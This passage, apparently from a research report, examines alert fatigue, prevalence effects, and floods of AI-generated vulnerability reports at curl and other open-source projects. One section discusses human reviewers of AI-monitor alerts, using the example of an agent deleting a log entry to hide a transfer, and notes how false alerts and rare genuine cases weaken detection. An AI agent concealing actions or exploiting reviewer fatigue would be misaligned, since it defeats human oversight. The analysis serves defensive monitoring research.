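The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge, up from 64% a year earlier. That figure is a share of respondents, most of them in banking, technology, cybersecurity and government, but it is easily mistaken for a share of alerts. One in five respondents said they met false positives "very frequently (>80%)", up from 13% the year before, but the question did not specify what the 80% was a percentage of. People's experience of their alert queues probably did get worse, but we cannot calculate the precision of the alerts from these answers.

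### Did false alarms cause the Target breach?

The 2013 theft of customer data from the American retailer Target is a standard example of alert fatigue. *Stop alert fatigue*, an opinion column in SC Media, states that Target's security staff overlooked the crucial alerts because they had been dealing with so many false ones, but it cites no source for this.

*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate Commerce Committee staff, relies on press reports and expert analyses because Target had not yet finished its own investigation. Thieves entered the network on November 12 using credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor, and by November 30 they had infected most of the company's payment terminals. That day they also installed software to send the card data out of the network, which they updated twice around midnight on December 2.

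FireEye, a detection system that Target had recently bought, raised repeated urgent alerts. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The thieves began moving the stolen data out on December 2, so acting on the alerts within about two days could have prevented the loss. Target learned of the breach only on December 12, from the Department of Justice. The thieves took 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

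Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a team in Bangalore noticed the FireEye alarm and passed it to Target's security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. Bloomberg Businessweek investigated, interviewing more than ten former Target employees and eight other people with knowledge of the hack. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes a passage from that investigation, which says only that Minneapolis did not react "for some reason". Target told Reuters that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

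If Target's statement is right, reviewers opened the alert and misjudged it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Distrust could explain the misjudgement, but so could a vague description of the malware or a poor procedure for urgent cases. The Senate staff's account of the alerts does not mention false alarms as a reason. False alarms may therefore have caused the miss, but this is unproven.

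The link between false alarms and another part of the failure is somewhat better documented. FireEye could delete malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) quotes a Reuters report in which experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known for wrongly flagging harmless data and could halt email and web traffic. Customers in general seem to have given up an automatic safeguard because of its past errors, though the experts were not describing Target's own reasons.

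Dissent also mentions a breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus that fits the usual story better. Staff reportedly mistook almost 60,000 alarms that the hackers had set off for false positives and dismissed them.

### When people stop trusting an alarm

Experiments show that people adjust to an alarm's reliability. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises several in which researchers told participants that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Participants complied with the alarm about as often as they were told it was right. When they could check an unreliable alarm, they checked more often and took longer to respond. When the alarm gave too little information to check, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all.

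Acting on alerts only as often as they are genuine would work very badly when few of them are. If one alert in a hundred is genuine and a reviewer acts on one in a hundred without looking into them, the reviewer will nearly always miss the genuine one. Whether this happens in practice depends on how easily reviewers can tell genuine alerts from false ones.

In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) used the records of 112 primary care clinicians from January 2010 to June 2013 to study how they responded to software that reminded them of recommended care and warned them about drugs. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated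 earlier ones for the same patient.

Yet the clinicians did not become less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, as they would have if they had simply become desensitised, and their overall workload had no clear effect. Repetition seems to have mattered more than ordinary fatigue. Acceptance rates also don't distinguish careless refusals from sensible ones, and some may have been sensible, since a doctor who has already considered a reminder has little reason to act on it the fourth time.

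In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to adjust for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. However, areas with many false warnings could also differ in ways that the regression did not capture.

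*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States by JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, found evidence against a cry-wolf effect. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not correlate with the actual share in their county, and the actual share did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to protect themselves. But the survey relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted casualties. The size of the cry-wolf effect is therefore unsettled, even for a hazard that researchers have studied for years.

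Security analysts seem to distrust some kinds of alert more than others. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed had little respect for commercial tools that gave no reason for an alarm. They trusted rules they had written themselves for the specific network, especially rules that combined several sources of evidence. An analyst can therefore ignore one tool almost completely and still react immediately to another.

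Some interviewees also described the opposite pressure, to escalate too many alerts. Analysts at companies that monitor other organisations' networks passed on many doubtful alarms because they feared looking incompetent or incurring fines. The extra work then falls on the customer or a senior team. The researchers interviewed a small group, mostly in Britain, whom they reached through senior managers, so the findings describe how distrust can work but not how common it is.

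### Missing what is rare

Even a reviewer who trusts the alarm and has enough time may be less likely to recognise something that seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. Participants in a simplified version of airport baggage screening looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, participants were quicker to decide that an image contained none.

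Experts show the effect too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 breast scans, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, during which cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same scans in a session where half the cases were cancer, they missed 12%.

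The size of the effect depends on the task. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong button. Using more realistic baggage images, Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that many misses remained even when searchers could correct them. A reviewer who reads a long record before closing an alert is unlikely to press the wrong button too quickly, but could still stop reading too soon.

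In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock looked for the same effect in email. Participants did simulated office work with 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. At 1%, however, each person saw only three attacks, so a single mistake changed that person's score by a third. Sawyer and Hancock also pointed out that when a filter stops most attacks, the remaining ones become rarer in the inbox and people get worse at spotting them.

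Layman and Roden tested 52 volunteers on security alerts and analysed the results of 51. They recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at an American university. Each alert showed that someone had logged in from two cities within a short time, and participants used a written guide to decide whether to escalate or dismiss it. Each participant saw 50 alerts, of which 25 were false in one group and 43 (86%) in the other. Participants did not know how reliable the alerts were and received no feedback during the main task.

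The median participant caught about 85% of the genuine alerts in both groups. The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer, with a median of almost 19 minutes compared with just over 13. Of the alerts the median participant escalated, 33% were genuine in that group, compared with 80% in the other.

Most of that last drop follows from the precision formula rather than from worse judgement. If people in the second group had judged each alert as well as the median person in the first, they would have escalated about 6 of the 7 genuine alerts and 9 of the 43 false ones, for a precision of about 39%. The remaining gap is small, and both groups classified about three-quarters of all alerts correctly. The clearer effect was slower reviews, which matter in a flood because they reduce capacity just when more alerts are arriving.

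False alerts may still make reviewers worse at catching genuine ones. In the experiment, the average share of genuine alerts caught fell from 78% to 69%, and with so few participants and only seven genuine alerts in one group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The session also lasted under an hour, far less than a shift. Precision of 14% is much higher than in many real queues, and Layman and Roden note that Sawyer and Hancock found their effect only at 1%.

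Working analysts do not necessarily become careless. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 staff judged real alarms from their own centre and were right 83% of the time, though they seldom gave a correct justification. A supervisor who saw only their decisions could not easily tell whether they understood the alarms or had learned which kinds were usually harmless. Of the 227 successful attacks that the supercomputing centre investigated over two decades, the team detected 66% on the same day, despite a huge volume of alerts in the later years. Some of those detections came from evidence other than alerts, and network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 attacks that occurred while Yang and colleagues had alert data.

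### Reviewing alerts about AI systems

The time shortage carries over most directly to AI monitoring, because it depends on how many alerts there are and how long each takes to review. It may be worse for reviewers of AI agents, whose records can run to thousands of steps and whose actions may look reasonable one at a time. A reviewer could recognise a known computer virus in two minutes, but is much less likely to discover in that time that an agent deleted a log entry to conceal an earlier transfer.

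The prevalence effect probably carries over too, though its size is uncertain because reading a transcript differs from searching a picture. In the example of the million sessions, 0.9% of alerts were genuine on an ordinary day, close to the lowest rate tested by Wolfe and colleagues and by Sawyer and Hancock. If reviewers missed 30% of the genuine cases they opened, as in the baggage experiment, the team would find about three on an ordinary day instead of 4.5, and about 0.6 during the flood instead of 0.9. A monitor could reduce these misses by pointing to the suspicious step, or increase them by pointing to the wrong one. Managers can measure the miss rate by placing known cases among the real alerts.

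Learned distrust is harder to predict. People who review AI alerts may not find out for days, or ever, whether an alert was genuine, so they have less to base their distrust on. Unlike a household that hears a siren, they also have professional duties and can look at the evidence. But they see far more alerts than any household does, and monitors that are themselves AI models may give fluent explanations for false alerts. If reviewers come to distrust particular kinds of alert, as the analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews did, repeated false alerts about one behaviour could make them dismiss genuine alerts about it while still taking others seriously. This change might not be visible in an average response rate for the whole queue.

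Researchers have begun to gather direct evidence on people who work with AI monitors. In *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), Neil Kale and colleagues had people discuss an agent's behaviour with an AI monitor and then revise the monitor's judgement of how suspicious the behaviour was. Human review helped most when people saw only the cases the monitor had already flagged, which raised the detection rate by about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%. This supports having people check a monitor's alerts, but the study did not measure how well they would do after weeks of almost entirely false alerts. The security and medical studies remain the closest guide to that.

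## What did AI-generated bug reports do to the projects that received them?

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and change, have already received large numbers of AI-generated bug reports. As with the public side of California's portal, anyone can send a report with almost no effort, and a small team, often of volunteers, has to check them. The best-documented case is curl, because its lead, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures and explains nearly every change of policy. In 2025 most reports to curl were wrong. By the autumn of 2026 most described something real, but the team was busier than ever and had already stopped accepting reports for a month.

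### Invented flaws at curl

In April 2019 curl began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities, submitted through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The bounty eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. By September 2025 the project was getting three or four reports a week, about twice its average since 2019 (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Someone on the seven-person security team usually replied within an hour, and several members then spent hours or days checking whether the report was right.

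The share of reports that proved genuine fell from about 15% to below 5% by the time the bounty ended, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI in bug reporting. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg analyzed a typical false report. It named a function that did not exist, described a crash that had never happened, and included the output of a debugging session that nobody had run. A chatbot had invented the evidence, and the sender may have believed all of it.

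In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, and the team confirmed none of them. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of December 20, 2025 that it felt like a week of doing nothing but handling reports. Genuine reports still got through, some of them by email, and the team had a fourth vulnerability ready to announce with its January release.

curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive for junk, and moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Fewer reports came in. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of February 12, 2026 cautions that the drop might be temporary and that some AI slop (worthless AI-generated material) had already arrived through GitHub. Because curl made both changes at the same time, nobody could tell which had caused the drop.

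The curl project took security reports through GitHub for only a month. GitHub emailed the full text of every private report, and the team could not turn this off, which could have leaked flaws before the team fixed them. The team also could not publish rejected reports or label them as slop. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the move a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty.

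### Better reports, and more of them

The reports received after March were different. In the second week of April, the team received seven and confirmed one, and several of the others described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. Reports so far that year had arrived at a little over double the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of April 11, 2026. The confirmed share had returned to about 16%.

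| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty reports reviewed in 2024 | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | 3–4 a week by September | Below 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 through HackerOne | None |
| Spring 2026 | Just over double the 2025 rate | About 16% |
| One day in May 2026 | 18 | Not published |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not published |
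| One email in November 2026 | 45 | 11% |

Precision recovered to more than three times its 2025 level, but reviewers still had more reports to turn down because the volume had doubled. For every 100 reports in 2025, the team found at most five vulnerabilities and turned down at least 95 reports. At double the volume and a 16% rate, it would find 32 vulnerabilities and turn down 168 reports that were not vulnerabilities, an increase of about three-quarters.

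Many reports that did not identify a vulnerability still led to a repair. About 43% of the reports that curl received in the earlier part of 2026 described a real bug that had no bearing on security. If the share confirmed as vulnerabilities stayed near 16%, roughly four in ten identified neither a vulnerability nor a bug. Such reports can still be careful and accurate, for example when they describe behaviour that curl's manual already explains. The estimate can therefore be consistent with *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), which says that slop has practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem is now "high volume, high quality".

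Accurate reports can also take longer to handle than fabricated ones. A reviewer can close a fabricated report after finding that a function it cites does not exist. When a report includes a working reproducer, the team has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the fault. If so, the team has to write a fix, identify the affected versions and publish an advisory. According to Stenberg's slides, this work takes hours to days per issue, most of it spent on the assessment, since the fix is usually quick. The slides also list duplicates as a problem, because several people run the same tools on the same code.

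The style of the reports adds to maintainers' work. Stenberg complains that they are repetitive and hundreds of lines long, although they often include good reproducers, which used to be the hardest part for a reporter to produce. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months showed signs of AI. curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words.

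On one Thursday in May, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours. Two years earlier, that many had taken two months, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of May 18, 2026. The team tried to clear them quickly because it did not know when the next such day would come. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and worried about the other maintainers.

Users benefited from this. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, and one of them had been in the code since March 2001, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. However, only four were of medium severity, and the rest were low.

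### A month without reports

In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the HackerOne form would close on July 1 and reopen on August 3, and that nobody would act on reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports could still go to GitHub, and customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. The maintainers would not read emergency reports until August either. They also delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the reports that would pile up.

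Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the pause was a success. The maintainers felt relief within days and went back to features and documentation they had neglected for months. Only one person appears to have tried to get around the closure, by sending an email that Stenberg ignored. No company bought a support contract to keep its access, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried.

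The closure conflicted with the rules for CVEs, the shared public identifiers for vulnerabilities. curl assigns its own CVEs, and organisations that do so must respond to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg refused to promise this for July, arguing that the body above curl in the system could assign an identifier in an emergency. Nobody needed an emergency identifier that month. At the end of July, Stenberg said "We don't know yet" about whether attackers had gained anything from the closure.

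The flood of reports continued after the pause. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of October 24, 2026 that about ten reports a day came in over an October weekend and the days after it. His 2025 estimate implies 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, so ten reports a day would take 15 to 120 hours. Seven people working eight hours a day on nothing else would have 56 hours, and the team also had to maintain curl.

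Since October 26, reporters have filed curl flaws of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub, and only high and critical flaws stay private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. The change does not reduce the work each report requires, but it lets outsiders help. It also lets attackers read about a flaw before users have the fix, a risk Stenberg accepted for lesser flaws because the maintainers were close to their limit.

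The team had also considered dismissing every low-severity report. But a reporter can appeal when a project refuses to issue a CVE, and someone else will then issue one if the flaw is real. A project that ignores minor reports therefore still has to deal with them later. Instead, the team has gradually raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg wants to reject more reports in which an AI model has combined curl's options in a way that no real program would.

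### Forty-five findings in one email

At the end of October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service with which the AI company Anthropic searches important open-source code for vulnerabilities. On November 5 an automated email arrived with 45 of them. Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low, and the package included reproducers and, in many cases, proposed fixes. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the team made of them:

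- Five (11.1%) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- Thirty-six were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs.
- One was backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the very vulnerability that it warned about.

The precision of this batch was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as genuine, which is below curl's average for the year, and 91% if any real fault counts. Part of the gap comes from curl's stricter standard, under which the team classified some findings as ordinary bugs that it might have called low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier. Comparing the precision of two channels, or of one channel in two years, therefore requires knowing how the recipients distinguished vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs.

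The batch kept curl's maintainers busy for days, even though curl had requested it and the sender was competent. Stenberg filed the findings one by one over several days to soften the effect on the team. By November 18, eleven of the faults were still unfixed, and the team had not started on another 23 bugs that Anthropic had reported but not called vulnerabilities. Few of the faults would have affected a user, because the scanner finds them by reading code rather than by running into problems. Stenberg suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

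Leaving would also mean giving up useful findings, though. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same service to find curl's most serious flaw in three years, which could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. If the curl team had ignored the sender to avoid the trivial findings, it would have lost this one too.

### How far other projects had the same trouble

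For a time curl seems to have been unusual. Comparable bounty programmes, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no surge when the share of curl's reports that were valid collapsed. Everyone had the same AI tools, so the tools alone cannot explain what happened at curl. Its fame and bounty may have attracted people looking for easy money, but Ruby, Node and Rails were also well known, and no one has shown what made the difference.

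By the spring of 2026, the second wave, which consisted of better reports, was much more widespread. In April, people from 27 other projects, including Ruby, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing it too. Respondents chose to take part, so the poll does not measure how many projects were not seeing it.

According to Liu and colleagues, the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, reported in February 2026 that AI-generated security reports were taking up a lot of volunteers' time and disrupting normal development. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, said in March that the AI reports reaching Linux had changed from junk to "real reports". Mozilla said the same month that it had confirmed and fixed vulnerabilities AI had found in Firefox, which were reported with test cases its engineers could run.

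*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes how Linux maintainers have redirected duplicate AI-generated reports away from the kernel's private security list. A private list keeps a flaw secret until a fix is ready, which is less useful once several people have found the same flaw with similar tools. Kernel contributors must also disclose any AI help, and a human has to sign off on the work.

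Two larger organisations closed channels. On October 1, 2026, Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its reward programme for open-source software, according to its published rules. The news site BleepingComputer linked the pause to a surge of AI spam. HackerOne had suspended some bounties by early April, though its platform stayed open to projects such as curl. In a headline, the trade publication Dark Reading attributed that decision to an "AI-led remediation crisis", which suggests that there were too few people to fix the real flaws being reported. A channel can therefore close because it receives too many valid reports, as well as because most of its reports are false.

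The people in these accounts wanted a reward, a line on their CV or safer software. Each sent in a report or two without seeing what the others were sending, and none of the accounts describes a deliberate attack on a reporting channel. Recipients still closed their channels after months of this uncoordinated pressure, which gives some encouragement to anyone who wants to force a channel to close.

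### What 120,918 bug reports show

Accounts from individual projects can be misleading, because the maintainers with the worst experiences have the most reason to publish them. Liu and colleagues therefore studied all the bug reports that 101 projects received between January 2024 and September 2026. They started with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of eight programming languages and kept the 376 that had some recent activity and between 500 and 4,000 issues in that period. They then picked 100 of these at random and added the Linux kernel. An AI model separated bug reports from other messages and classified each report. A second model repeated the classification, and three human reviewers settled disagreements between the two models.

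A report counted as AI-involved if the discussion showed that AI had found the bug (396 reports) or had helped a person report a bug they had found themselves (2,508), or if a maintainer suspected AI (96). These 3,000 reports made up 2.5% of the 120,918 total. The AI-involved share grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026, while the total number of bug reports remained fairly stable. Reports of bugs that AI had found on its own rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

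#### Whether the reports were right

Liu and colleagues classified a report as valid if the maintainers confirmed the bug, invalid if they rejected it, and uncertain if they did neither.

| Type of report | Valid | Invalid | Uncertain | Valid among those decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug found by AI | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| Bug found by a person, with AI help | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
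| Suspected AI | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| All other reports | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

Among decided cases, 61% of AI-involved reports were valid, against 51% of the others. The difference disappears when the researchers compare reports to the same project in the same quarter, so it seems to reflect where and when people used AI. But AI-involved reports were more complete, and more often included the steps to reproduce the bug and the behaviour the user expected. A complete report is therefore weaker evidence of a real bug than it used to be.

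Among the AI-involved reports that maintainers reached a decision on, the valid share rose by almost five percentage points a quarter, after adjusting for the project and AI's role. This fits the change that Stenberg and Kroah-Hartman described. But the uncertain share also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. Some of that increase must be because maintainers had had only weeks to answer the latest reports when the researchers collected the data in October.

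#### What predicted a valid report

The researchers used a statistical model to find which features were associated with validity in the 68,773 reports that had a clear verdict. The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of a report being valid are the number of valid reports divided by the number of invalid ones, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a feature is associated with twice the odds.

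Reports were more likely to be valid if AI had been used to reproduce and test the bug, with an odds ratio of 2.25. If half of otherwise similar reports were valid, about 69% of those with AI-assisted testing would be. The odds ratio was 1.42 for using AI to diagnose the problem and 1.05 for using it to write the report, though the researchers could not distinguish the second from no effect. Reports were also more likely to be valid if someone had found the bug by reviewing code or by fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs) than if it had turned up in everyday use. Among reports with missing information, those that did not name the affected component were the least likely to be valid.

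These are associations, and people who test a bug before reporting it may be more careful in other ways. Liu and colleagues also tested their own advice by submitting 53 reports of bugs that AI had found through fuzzing. Each report included a small reproducer that a person had rerun on the latest version, and named a person who would answer questions. By the time of writing, maintainers had confirmed 37 and rejected two, and the other 14 had no clear verdict. The researchers had no comparison group of careless reports from the same source, so the trial does not separate the effect of the advice from the effects of fuzzing and their own expertise.

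A reproducer does not by itself prove that a bug report is valid. Maintainers rejected eight of the 34 reproducers that were openly AI-generated (24%), compared with 5% of the others. The AI-generated sample is small, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

#### How maintainers responded

Maintainers did more work on reports that a person had written with AI help. In the first 30 days, they took about half an action more on each than on comparable reports, where an action is something like testing the bug or asking for information. Reports without known AI involvement averaged two actions. Maintainers asked more questions about the AI-assisted reports even though these were more complete. The researchers think maintainers had to separate what the person had seen from what the AI had guessed.

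Bugs that AI found by itself got much less attention. Fewer than one in five of these reports received any reply from a maintainer within 30 days, and they drew about one fewer action than comparable reports. Of the 160 that maintainers closed within 90 days, 96 had no clear verdict and 71 had no comments. Liu and colleagues suggest maintainers have little reason to look into a theoretical fault when it has affected no users and nobody is there to answer questions.

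The study's most worrying result for anyone who relies on a reporting channel is that maintainers left about 247 of the 396 AI-found reports undecided. If these were valid as often as the decided ones, about 167 would describe real bugs. The true number is probably lower, because maintainers tend to settle the clearest cases first. Most of the bugs would also be minor. But the reports were not properly considered, even though the channels were open and, judging by the stable totals, not flooded.

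Maintainers have also started to use AI, mostly to examine code and suggest fixes. It contributed to 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 3.4% in 2026. Five projects accounted for nearly two-thirds of the AI-assisted replies in 2026, so few teams have gained much from it yet.

The study has important limits as evidence about security reports. It covers public bug trackers, whereas projects usually receive vulnerability reports in private, as curl did until October. It counts a report as involving AI only if someone mentioned or suspected it. Stenberg saw AI in every recent report to curl, so the 11% for September is probably well below the real figure, and many reports in the comparison group may have involved AI too, which would hide any difference between the groups. The cap of 4,000 issues left out the busiest projects, where a surge in reports would be easiest to see.

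### Less open projects

Afroz and colleagues studied a broader set of contributions, mainly pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They call the problem "AI-DDoS", after denial-of-service attacks. They collected 1.2 million pull requests and 822,000 issues (such as bug reports and feature requests) from 294 popular repositories. They then used data from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 as if earlier patterns had continued, and compared the forecast with what happened.

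Pull requests were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 more a week across all the projects. The share that maintainers accepted was about 1% lower than expected. For people who contributed only once to a project, it was 18% lower, which implies a fall from about half to about two-fifths. These one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, though complaints about AI slop often blame them. Nearly all the rest came from people who contributed more than once.

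The number of issues was 8% below the forecast, although the researchers had expected a rise. It rebounded late in the year, which they attribute to newer AI agents that scan code and write bug reports. The forecasts for issues are less reliable than those for pull requests. When the researchers ran the same test on 2024, as though AI had arrived a year earlier, the method found false effects on issues but none on pull requests. Even for pull requests, only the timing links the change to AI, because the researchers did not identify which contributions involved AI and had no comparison group of unaffected projects.

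In the study's survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 73% said they were likely to tighten the automatic checks that a submission must pass, and 71% to close submissions with obvious warning signs without reviewing them. Only 39% were likely to require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. Afroz and colleagues warn that the easiest defences also keep out newcomers, some of whom would have become maintainers. Projects that use these defences may therefore have fewer reviewers later. The survey asked only what people would do, so it cannot show whether this has begun.

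### Whether anyone missed a serious flaw

No public account seems to identify a serious flaw that a project missed because of AI-generated reports. The best evidence from curl suggests that the project could still catch serious flaws. Tong reported the dangerous upload flaw on September 15, when the project was already under heavy pressure. The report included a complete reproducer, so the security team could quickly see that it was real, and they confirmed it within hours. It was the first flaw that curl had rated high since October 2023. The team shortened its release schedule by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14, together with 21 lesser ones.

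The timing was fortunate, because if Tong had found the flaw in early July, the curl team would not have read about it until a month later, unless a paying customer had raised it first. Nobody can say whether someone else found a serious flaw that month and gave up on reporting it, because unsent reports leave no record. An attacker who had found the same flaw would also have kept quiet about it.

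The record is therefore good evidence that a large number of honest reports can lead a project to close its reporting channel, even when most of them are accurate. The evidence about what happens to users afterwards is weak.

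## Has anyone flooded a reporting channel on purpose?

People have deliberately flooded public channels, but in the clearest cases they were trying to make an opinion look popular. None of the best-documented cases clearly shows a sender burying a particular warning. Security researchers recognised by about 2001 that an intruder could hide behind false alerts, but there is little public evidence that intruders have done so.

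Judging a case takes evidence of what the senders intended, what changed as a result and how anyone found out.

### False alerts as cover for an intrusion

In March 2001, the FBI warned of an unreleased program called Stick that would supposedly disarm intrusion detection systems. Stick and a similar tool called Snot automated alert flooding, in which an attacker sends traffic that imitates attacks so that the detector raises false alerts. Both tools exploited the public detection rules of Snort, a popular free detector.

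*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Tedesco and Aickelin, 2013) describes three possible consequences of flooding an intrusion detector with alerts. The detector's storage can fill up, so it stops keeping records. Alerts can arrive faster than the detector can pass them on, so it loses some or stops working. Or the analyst can receive so many false alerts that the real attacks no longer stand out. Hiring more analysts would help only with the last problem. If the storage fills up, reviewers can't later recover what the detector didn't record.

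Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 by having the program ignore most traffic outside an established connection between two computers. This made false alerts harder to trigger. But some real attacks need no connection, and Snort still had to raise alerts for those, so an attacker could imitate them to trigger false alerts.

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, warn that attackers may use a flood of alerts to conceal a real attack, but neither that paper nor a second one, from 2013, cites an incident in which someone did. Both papers report tests of a method of throttling alerts, using traffic recorded at a hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference. In the 2013 test, 80 seconds of attack traffic set off about 300,000 alerts, which would take 50,000 hours to review at ten minutes each. Nearly all of them came from one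 repeated attack, though, so a team that grouped them would have had little to read. Neither paper reports whether the contestants were trying to distract anyone.

The Neiman Marcus breach, with its almost 60,000 dismissed alarms, comes closer to a real example. But break-ins often set off alarms, and nothing published suggests that these hackers did so on purpose. The tactic is well understood, and tools for it have circulated, but its use in real attacks is poorly documented. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because companies seldom publish the details of a break-in, and a company fooled by a flood might never find out.

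### About 33,000 tips from two people

Over three years, two people sent about 33,000 tips to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC takes tips about possible violations from insiders and outsiders. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the sender can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. These figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and a law firm advisory, Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024).

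| Fiscal year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 12,322 | None reported | 12,322 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | About 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

The SEC's report does not identify the two people, explain their motive or state whether their tips were false, so it is unclear whether they meant to flood the channel. They could be hoping for awards, pursuing a grievance or honestly reporting trades they find suspicious.

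In fiscal 2024, the two people more than doubled the number of tips that reached the SEC, but no public figures show whether this slowed the handling of other tips. Arnold & Porter's advisory, which draws on a former chief of the SEC's whistleblower office, argues that the tips divert resources from real fraud but does not estimate how much. Spending five minutes on each of 14,000 tips would take nearly 1,200 hours, more than half a year's work for one person. Staff may need far less time if they can recognise the two people's tips and set them aside together.

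The SEC does report delays in a separate queue, where people claim awards for having helped in a successful case. It says frivolous claims slow its review of better ones. In fiscal 2025 it barred five claimants under its power to exclude people who repeatedly make such claims, but its report does not connect any of them with the flood of tips.

The number of awards is not a useful measure of delay either. The SEC gave awards to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and 48 in fiscal 2025. But it can give an award only after an investigation has led to a penalty, so those awards mostly reflect how it handled tips from earlier years.

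The effect on the SEC's statistics is easier to see. Fiscal 2023 looked like a record year until the SEC disclosed, a year later, that two people had sent more than a third of the tips. Without theirs, the total fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024. Tips from everyone else then rose by more than a third in 2025, but the overall total rose by only 8% because the two people sent fewer. Arnold & Porter point out that the breakdown by type of violation is also unreliable, because the SEC left the two people's tips in it.

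California's annual summary of AI incidents could have the same problem. A few people who send many of the reports could create a false trend or hide a real one. Readers of an anonymised summary could not tell unless Cal OES also published how many people had sent the reports.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

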